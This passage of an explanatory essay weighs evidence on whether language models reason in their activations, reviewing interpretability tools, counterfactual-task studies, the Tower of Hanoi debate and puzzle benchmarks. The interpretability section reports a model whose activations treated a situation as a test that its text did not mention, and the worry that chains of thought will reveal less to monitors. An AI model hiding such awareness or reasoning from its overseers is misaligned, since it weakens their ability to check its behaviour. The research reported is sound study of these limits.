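and the minus sign means that 1.2 m is longer. You can get there by converting both lengths to metres and subtracting, which gives 0.04 − 0.08. You can also compare the numerals (+1.96) and the units (−2) separately and add the results. Both methods are exact.

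The steering experiments favoured the second method, which would always give the right answer if a model added the two differences precisely. The evidence that the models use it crudely comes from their errors in close comparisons and from the fitted formulas, not from the steering experiments.

### Newer tools

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), says Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The change is partly due to concern that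 models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so their chains of thought will reveal less.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic, the pair is scored during training on how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original. The descriptions are poor at first and become more informative as the reconstruction improves.

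This avoids some of the selection effects, because nobody has to choose the categories in advance and the method works on a large commercial model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its text did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such cases with independent methods. The findings are good evidence that a model's activations can contain relevant thoughts that its text leaves out. But recognizing a test need not take a long chain of reasoning, and a description of what an activation contains does not explain how the model computed it.

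The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Other methods look for individual concepts. Anthropic reports finding a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output, and the same research introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers. The lens averages measurements from many positions in text, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results. In tests they present as preliminary, the new version revealed the intermediate results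 of a model's reasoning more reliably, including some that were present but that the older version had missed.

Cammarata is more optimistic that networks are easier to read than people thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have an understandable role, even in models with trillions of parameters. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model seemed to respond to two unrelated things, animal faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks it detects pointy objects, since it also responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann.

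In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary figure for the newer Qwen3-32B is roughly 90%. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active alongside a neuron for socks. The fast adder presents the same difficulty, because its separate carry checks give little hint of addition. Cammarata's result, if it holds up, would make deep reasoning easier to find, but researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do in combination.

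### What the claim has to predict

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the weakness of current tools is no evidence that models do deep internal reasoning. Finding nothing with these tools is slight evidence against it, and finding nothing with better tools would be stronger evidence.

Sceptics can also ask what the claim of hidden reasoning rules out. If its defenders treat every simple rule found in a model as only the part that current tools can detect, and every wrong answer as a sound method that something else overrode, then no result is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Since the probabilities of all possible results add up to one, no result can be more likely either, so no result can support the claim. Some versions of the heuristics hypothesis have the same defect.

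This seems right to me as a demand on the claim, and defenders can meet it without waiting for better interpretability tools.

A model that reasons deeply in its activations should solve unfamiliar problems that take many dependent steps, even when it has to answer immediately. It should also still perform well when one assumption of a familiar task changes but the procedure stays the same. Researchers can test both predictions by checking the model's answers, regardless of how much they can see inside it.

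## What does it mean when a model fails on an altered version of a task?

A person who understands addition can learn to add in base 9 from a few sentences of instruction. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can do the same. They took tasks that models already did well, changed one assumption in each, and measured how far accuracy fell. Researchers call these altered tasks "counterfactual tasks".

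Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function:

$$y = f_w(x)$$

An altered task changes conditions that people normally take for granted, such as the use of base 10, but keeps the procedure for getting from the question to the answer. A model that has a general procedure should do about as well as before, provided the new conditions don't make the task harder. If its method works only under the usual conditions, its accuracy should drop.

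### Adding in base 9

Addition in base 9 works like ordinary column addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. The digits run from 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right is the number of nines. To add 36 and 47, you add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, so you write the 4 and carry the 1. Then you add 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8. The answer is 84, where base 10 gives 83.

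The addition rules that researchers have found inside models fail in base 9. In base 10, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 7 gives a sum ending in 3, but in base 9 the sum ends in 4. The circle with period 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found would also give the wrong last digit. A model that adds only in these ways would need new rules, or would have to convert the numbers to base 10 and back, so the bag-of-heuristics account predicts a large drop in accuracy.

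Wu and colleagues tried 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. GPT-4, the strongest of their four models, got these results:

| Base | Not asked for steps | Asked for steps | Asked for steps, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% | 87% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% | 89% |

The other models did far worse. When asked for steps, GPT-3.5 got 10% of the base-9 sums right, and Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 got about 1%.

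GPT-4 did worse in bases 9 and 11 than in bases 8 and 16, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, which probably appear much more often in the training text. Prompting GPT-4 for a chain of thought with "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy in base 9 by 15 percentage points but lowered it in base 8 by 22.

The other prompt did not forbid written steps, so the scores in the first column don't measure only what GPT-4 could do in its activations. But if it had been able to add reliably in base 9 without writing anything down, it would have scored far above 23%. The low score is good evidence that GPT-4 in 2023 lacked human-level hidden reasoning, at least in unfamiliar arithmetic.

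### The other ten tasks

The next table gives GPT-4's accuracy on all eleven tasks. The results are for prompts that asked for steps, except for writing programs, which the researchers tested only without that request. A range means they tried several alterations.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98% | 39% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% |
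| Writing a program | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 83% | 41% |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Word order | 76% | 66–70% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions | 98% | 9–71% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down or on its side | 86% | 47–52% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Tuning of one or two strings | 43% | 10–26% |
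| Naming a note in a famous melody | Key | 64% | 45% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% |

A model might fail because it has not understood the new conditions. Wu and colleagues checked for this by asking easier questions that depended on those conditions. In base 9, they asked which number comes after one such as 28 (the answer is 30), and GPT-4 got 90% right. It always gave the correct starting squares for the knights and bishops, and when asked to work step by step, it always named the right notes on the retuned guitars. So in chess and guitar, GPT-4 did much worse even though it understood the change.

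Each chess opening was legal from only one of the two starting positions, so GPT-4 would have scored about 12% if it had ignored the swap and judged the openings with its usual 88% accuracy. Its actual score was close to the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the openings were legal. But it may instead have worked out the consequences of the swap in some cases and relied on the usual position in others.

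Evidence that common variants are easier is less consistent outside arithmetic. PaLM-2 did better when north and south were swapped, scoring 95% against 84%, perhaps because some plotting software points its vertical axis that way. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop-D, which is popular with guitarists, but it got only 31 of 120 chords right, compared with 29 for an uncommon tuning.

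Accuracy stayed above chance in most of the altered tasks. Guessing would almost never give the right base-9 sum, so even 23% accuracy requires some ability to add in base 9. But GPT-4 scored below the 17% expected from guessing on some of the altered compass directions. Wu and colleagues conclude that models do some reasoning and some reciting.

### Three explanations for a drop

One explanation is that the model recalls memorised cases and has none for the altered task. If so, it should do well only on variants common in its training text and fail almost completely on the others. A few examples should help little, because they supply only a few of the missing cases.

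The model may instead have a general procedure that is less reliable on the altered task because it has had less practice with it. Accuracy should then fall without collapsing, and models that are better at the usual task should also be better at the altered one. A few examples should help a lot by showing the model which procedure to apply. Mistakes should build up as the number of steps grows.

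The model may also fail because the new rule adds work. A musician naming the fifth note of "Happy Birthday" in an unusual key may find it in C major and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. If extra work causes the drop in accuracy, accuracy should recover when a tool does that work, people should show a similar drop, and a change that adds no work should not lower accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal, but they acknowledge that this is not always possible and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

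Higher accuracy on common variants could come from recall or from practice, since a common variant is both easier to memorise and better practised. The worked examples are more informative. Sixteen of them raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, although they contain only 32 columns of digits and base 9 has 81 possible pairs of digits. GPT-4 could not have copied most of what it needed from the examples, so it probably had a procedure that they helped it to use. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining gap and on the gains levelling off.

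They also take the results for longer sums as a sign of memorisation. Between two-digit and four-digit sums, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. But an unreliable procedure could produce a similar pattern. Suppose GPT-4 gets each column right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its accuracy on sums with $n$ columns is then $p^n$. In base 9, the two-digit result gives

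$$p^2 = 0.386, \quad \text{so} \quad p^4 = 0.386^2 \approx 0.15$$

which is almost exactly the observed accuracy on four-digit sums. This model is too simple, since accuracy in bases 11 and 16 fell considerably faster. Still, it shows that the gap can widen without any memorised base-10 answers. Errors that build up in this way could also contribute when reasoning models collapse on long puzzles.

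The arithmetic results fit an unpractised procedure better than pure recall, though GPT-4 may well have memorised many base-10 sums too. The extra work required by the altered task may also have contributed to the errors.

### The same problems for people and models

People who grew up with base 10 are also likely to be slow and make mistakes when they first try base 9. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they suggest that people might do worse on altered tasks under a time limit and could adapt if they had enough time to think and revise. Since the hidden-reasoning claim compares models with people, the most useful studies give both the same problems, and a dispute about analogies produced several such studies.

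Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most of their tests of analogy. In one kind of problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". GPT-3 had no special training for such problems, so Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to find analogies.

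Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data. They gave people and GPT-3 a made-up alphabet that began "x y l k w b f", so the letter after "k" was "w". GPT-3 did substantially worse than people on nearly every type of problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found similar results with altered alphabets in early 2024.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems also require counting, because a model has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. Language models are known to count badly, so the failures might come from the counting and not from any weakness at analogy.

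To test this, they gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code. GPT-4 usually used it to look up the letters' positions, without being told to. It then did about as well as the 196 people who had tried problems from the same set, while GPT-4 without the tool did significantly worse. A second made-up alphabet gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 was probably not relying on problems it had seen in training. Its mistakes also resembled people's. Of its 50 wrong answers to 120 problems, 23 followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the letters in two positions when the intended rule was to sort the letters.

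However, Webb and colleagues changed more than GPT-4's access to the tool. They told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no tool, but with the tool it typically wrote a long chain of thought. The improvement could have come from the code, the written reasoning, or both. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could solve these problems with written steps and a tool, but it doesn't show that counting was the only obstacle when GPT-4 answered immediately.

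### Lewis and Mitchell's answer

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, disagreed that the problems require counting. You don't need to know that "b" is the sixth letter of an altered alphabet to see which letter follows it. When they asked GPT-4 directly, it always gave the next letter in an altered alphabet correctly and almost always gave the previous one correctly.

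A larger comparison involved 263 people and three GPT models. Some alphabets had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. On the simplest problems, people were right 75% of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger.

The contrast was weaker on harder problems, which added a complication such as reversing the letters. With one complication, people got 36% right and GPT-3 got 33%. People's accuracy also dropped substantially when these problems used symbols. So people do not have a method that works equally well on everything. Lewis and Mitchell cite other research in which people reasoned better about familiar content.

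Lewis and Mitchell's other main test used grids of digits in which each row and column follows a pattern and one cell is blank. In the usual version, the blank is always at the bottom right. They moved the blank in one altered version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| Version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 72% | 81% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Blank in another place | 77% | 48% |

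Recall of particular grids does not easily explain these results, because unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference. Moving the blank should not have made the task much harder either, since people did no worse. GPT-4 also identified the blank's position correctly in all nine checks. It probably did worse when the blank moved because it had had far more practice at continuing a pattern than at filling a gap in the middle of one.

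In a third test, people and GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a given story. People were right 78% of the time whether the correct story came first or second. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. Rewording the correct story lowered both scores, from 78% to 70% for people and from 86% to 72% for GPT-4. With only 18 stories, Lewis and Mitchell could not tell whether GPT-4 was really more sensitive to wording than people.

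The grid results show that scoring above the human average doesn't establish superior reasoning. GPT-4 beat people on the usual version but did much worse than they did after a change that barely affected human performance. Because the prompt asked for only the answer, this counts against the hidden-reasoning claim more directly than most such results. However, the finding applies to a model from 2023, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test any reasoning models.

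*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama-3.1 70B, like OpenAI's models, does worse with stranger alphabets. The study also looked for signs that the model represents "next" the same way in letter strings and other tasks. It did not find the pattern expected from a shared representation, but this may be because the tasks differed in other ways.

### A famous test with weak statistics

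The best-known study is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, which drew millions of views online, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. The researchers turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* lists the study's three main claims: models' accuracy varied between versions of the same question, fell when the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

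Many of its reported drops were small enough for chance to matter. A model that can solve 80% of such problems will often score between 72% and 88% on a sample of 100, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. A model also tends to get different versions of one question all right or all wrong, so they should not count as independent tests. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a 2026 re-evaluation of 20 models, allowed for differences between questions. It found that the drops were often statistically weak and came partly from biases in the dataset, although it also identified some specific failures.

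### Changing only what is familiar

Many altered tasks change both the rules and how familiar the material is, so it is hard to tell whether a model fails because the task takes extra work or because the model has had less practice with it. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test that keeps the task the same and changes only the names, dates and quantities.

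Researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then replaced the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers with invented ones of the same type. Each new version had to be consistent, so if an article mentioned 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Ten invented versions of each article gave 12,000 altered questions. An AI model drafted the material, and 15 people checked it, intervening in almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

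All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on the invented articles, but only by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, got 95.7% of questions right on the real articles and 92.3% on the invented ones.

The gap was larger, between 6.5 and 8.1 points, for reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. It was statistically significant in every model. The largest drop in the study, 15.7 points, came from one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on questions that require inference but not arithmetic or dates.

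Part of the gap has little to do with reasoning, because models also did worse when they only had to find an answer stated in the article. Their scores fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions where that answer had changed. GPT-OSS-20B dropped 7.0 points on these questions and 7.0 on reasoning questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped 3.1 points on finding answers and 7.8 on reasoning, so unfamiliar material seems to affect reasoning in particular in that model.

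More written reasoning didn't remove the gap. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes a chain of thought, was more accurate than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on both kinds of article, but its gap on reasoning questions was about 2.4 points larger. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its gap rose from 3.1 to 4.4 points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

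Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether models skip the reasoning and recite a memorised answer. If they do, their wrong answers about invented articles should often be the right answers about the real ones. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the reasoning questions that a model got wrong, and the researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the failures.

That is convincing for the invented articles but less so for the real ones. An article about an invented space programme contains little that resembles Apollo, so a model could recite memorised answers whenever a subject is familiar and still almost never do so in this test. Articles with only some invented names and numbers are a better test of this. Accuracy fell as the invented share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it rose further. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict between a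 model's memory and the article's content, which suggests that models do draw on memory when something in the text is familiar.

A model that draws on memory may still be reasoning. If it misreads a date in the Apollo article, it can correct the mistake from what it already knows, which it can't do with an invented article. A person who knows the history of space flight has the same advantage. The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether people's scores would drop by more or less than Claude's 3.4 points. But a model that answers 92% of questions correctly when the names and numbers are invented cannot be getting most of those answers from memory.

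## Do the failures persist in models that solve research problems?

When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on base-9 addition in 2023, it wrote at most a short explanation. Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, and in May 2026 one disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. If earlier models failed only because they wrote out too little of their working, reasoning models should no longer fail in the same ways.

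### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

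In Checker Jumping, checkers of two colours sit in a row and have to swap ends by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

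"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although most were well below their length limit. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When the prompt included the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, even though following a procedure should be much easier than finding one.

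The failures also didn't depend only on the number of moves. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data may have contained few of them. This would fit GPT-4's better results in number bases that programmers often use.

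In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, pointed out that the AI pioneer Herb Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi by computer in 1957, but conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues tested no people, so their results show that the models did worse than a simple program, which is a much higher standard than a person working without paper.

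### Did the models run out of room?

The quickest reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which exceeds Apple's limit of 64,000.

The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they reached the limit, and thinks they were stopping early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. The models were nearly always right and used under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

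The programs are weak evidence of reasoning, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, and a model could recall one. They do show that the models had the method available in some form, though the models could not reliably carry it out step by step in text.

Lawsen's other objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those cases, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. They replied that most models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, and that in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, long before output length could be a problem.

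### Small errors that add up

A collapse in accuracy may also exaggerate what has gone wrong. The calculation for longer base-9 sums applies here too. If each move is right with probability $p$, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks is

$$P(n) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

If $p$ is 99%, the model solves 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of nine-disk puzzles. The model is equally accurate on every move, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the decline looks like a sudden breakdown on a graph.

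Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticise Apple for leaving out this comparison. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test of the idea in which the prompt gave models an exact rule for the Tower of Hanoi. The rule was to write the move number in binary and use the position of the last 1, counting from the right, to identify the disk to move. Move 4 is 100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models had to list the first moves of a ten-disk solution, and their accuracy collapsed as the list got longer, as it had in Apple's study. The collapse closely followed the curve expected if small random errors were accumulating.

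A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, however. Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 97%, each move was right about 99.9% of the time, and at that rate Claude should have solved about 78% of eight-disk puzzles. But the solutions it tried in its chain of thought were almost always wrong with eight or more disks. Either its error rate per move rose with the size of the puzzle, or it changed its approach, for example by abbreviating. Accumulated errors can also hardly explain why it usually failed by about the fifth move of River Crossing.

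In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that it didn't have to write a long answer. Each request started from the position the model had reached. It still did badly with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more. In most runs, the two copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

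On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the same model succeeded even with 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled with four or five pairs when it held three. This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. That routine is impossible with three seats, so the solver has to search for a sequence that works. The solution for 100 pairs is nearly 200 trips long but takes little thought, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

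Khan and colleagues attribute the failures to the ban on tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes concluded that a solvable River Crossing puzzle was impossible. When it could write and run Python code, it solved one with 20 pairs after its simulation exposed a mistake in its first plan. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. Although the result with tools is more useful to an engineer, Apple's test is more relevant to the hidden-reasoning claim because Python code runs outside the model.

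Even after correction, the Apple results count against the idea that the models of early 2025 had a powerful and dependable reasoner in their activations, because such a reasoner should have been able to keep track of eight disks with a written record. The results are weaker evidence that the models did not reason at all, since a model with a sound method and an unreliable memory would have failed in much the same way.

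### Models after GPT-5.5

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong". He attributes them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. Kambhampati thinks Apple found something more lasting, a limit on how many steps a model's training has prepared it to follow, which he calls the "inference horizon". This limit appears to be higher in newer models, though the improvement is uneven.

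If Bubeck is right, the collapse should be gone, but if Kambhampati is right, it should have moved to larger puzzles.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) is related but tests neither prediction. The researchers ran six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, and report that accuracy dropped abruptly on harder versions, often by more than 50%. However, the strongest models they used, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, came out before GPT-5.5. They also treat an abrupt drop as a sign of heuristics and a gradual one as a sign of genuine algorithmic reasoning. But their own formula, in which the chance of success is $p$ to the power of the number of steps, gives a sharp drop even when the error rate per step is constant, so the shape of the drop doesn't show which one a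 model is using.

Better evidence about recent models comes from researchers who were building something else. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, designed a small network for logic puzzles and tested leading language models for comparison. They used very hard Sudokus, a six-digit variant called Snowflake Sudoku, and mazes of 30 by 30 squares in which the model had to mark a shortest path. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of the 200 puzzles in each set. By October the results were very different:

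| Model (October 2026) | Hard Sudoku | Snowflake Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

Each October score is based on 50 puzzles, and the Snowflake puzzles differed from April's. Even so, scores rose from zero to well above zero within six months, so the April failures did not reflect a permanent limit.

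In many of the remaining Sudoku failures, the model gave no answer to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 hit the limit of 100,000 tokens on 14 of its 50 puzzles, and the two OpenAI models' attempts ended in a technical error on 6 and 11. GPT-6.1 Sol also returned 12 grids that broke a basic rule of Sudoku, such as by repeating a digit within a row. In the mazes, the most common failure was a path longer than necessary. Almost as often, the models returned a badly formed grid, usually with one row of 29 characters instead of 30.

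These results favour Kambhampati's prediction over Bubeck's, though neither prediction was about Sudoku. Models have become far better at exact, many-step tasks, but they still make elementary mistakes on the hard ones. Testing Bubeck's statement directly would require using Apple's own puzzles, with the impossible cases removed, and comparing the results with what a steady error rate would produce.

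### Right answers from unintended rules

In the Apple puzzles, a model could have the right method and still get the wrong answer. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute looked instead for right answers reached by a method that would not generalise.

They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each one shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle illustrates a simple concept, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and its designers meant it to be easy for people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the puzzles to three reasoning models, both as images and as tables of numbers in which each colour had a code. The scores below are for a medium amount of reasoning and no tools:

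| Solver | Tables of numbers | Images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 5% |
| People | not tested | 73% |

Working from numbers, o3 was slightly more accurate than people working from pictures. But Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words and judged whether it captured the intended idea.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person gave exactly that rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer. Another puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size and then by colour code, and remove the first two. It also fitted the examples, but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour codes were arbitrary, so nobody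 who understood the puzzle would sort by them.

Across the whole set, the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw colours and had no numbers to sort, and the researchers had people's rules only for puzzles that those people had solved. With images, accuracy instead made the models look worse than they were, because they often stated the intended rule and then failed to produce the correct grid.

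An unintended rule is a shortcut, but finding it can still take reasoning. For example, "the second smallest of the rarest values" is more elaborate than "the one in the middle". The study is therefore better evidence that models reason differently from people than that they don't reason. It also bears on whether their reasoning is hidden, because in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the grid a model produced matched its stated rule. The text was therefore a fairly good guide to what the model had done for these puzzles.

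ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have been trained on it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore generated 1,600 new puzzles with the same 16 concepts, and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of the usual three. They tested only models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It did well on rules that depended on position (83% for "center") and badly on rules that required comparing or counting objects (33% for "count").

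Every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Small slips, rather than failure to find the right rule, could account for part of this low rate. A model with an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right would complete all ten only about 1% of the time. The best model may well have understood many of the puzzles and made occasional errors in applying the rule.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar representations even when their rules and scenes were quite different. The representations grouped less clearly by the broader concepts the designers had in mind. This is some evidence that the models form internal abstractions, though these only partly match the human categories.

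### Which weaknesses keep coming back?

The survey by Song and colleagues helps show which of these failures are isolated and which are part of a pattern. They distinguish failures that come from how developers build and train language models, failures confined to one field, and failures of robustness, in which a model succeeds on one version of a task but fails on a trivial variant.

Several of the recurring weaknesses would make the Tower of Hanoi difficult for models. Their working memory is limited, and earlier information in a text interferes with later updates much more than it does in people. In the puzzle, a model has to remember where each disk is now while hundreds of earlier positions are still in its input. Models also tend to keep following a familiar pattern after the rules have changed, as GPT-4 did when chess knights and bishops swapped places.

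Robustness failures persist even where models have clearly improved. GPT-3 mostly failed tests of whether a model can tell what a person believes, while GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini pass many standard versions. Small changes to the scenario still cause errors. The order of information in a prompt and its exact wording also affect answers when neither should matter.

Some of the failures are typical of people. Models favour information that agrees with what came before and give too much weight to the first number they see. Song and colleagues trace such biases partly to human writing in the training data. In this respect, training on text has made models more like people, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected.

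We can't use a survey of failures to estimate how common they are, because the survey collected papers that reported failures. Most of those papers also tested models from 2025 or earlier. The survey is useful as a list of things to check in a new model, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether that model will fail.

### The record in mathematics

The successes are much more recent. In 2025, reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems in several branches of mathematics.

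In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved the answer Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine, it did so in one shot.

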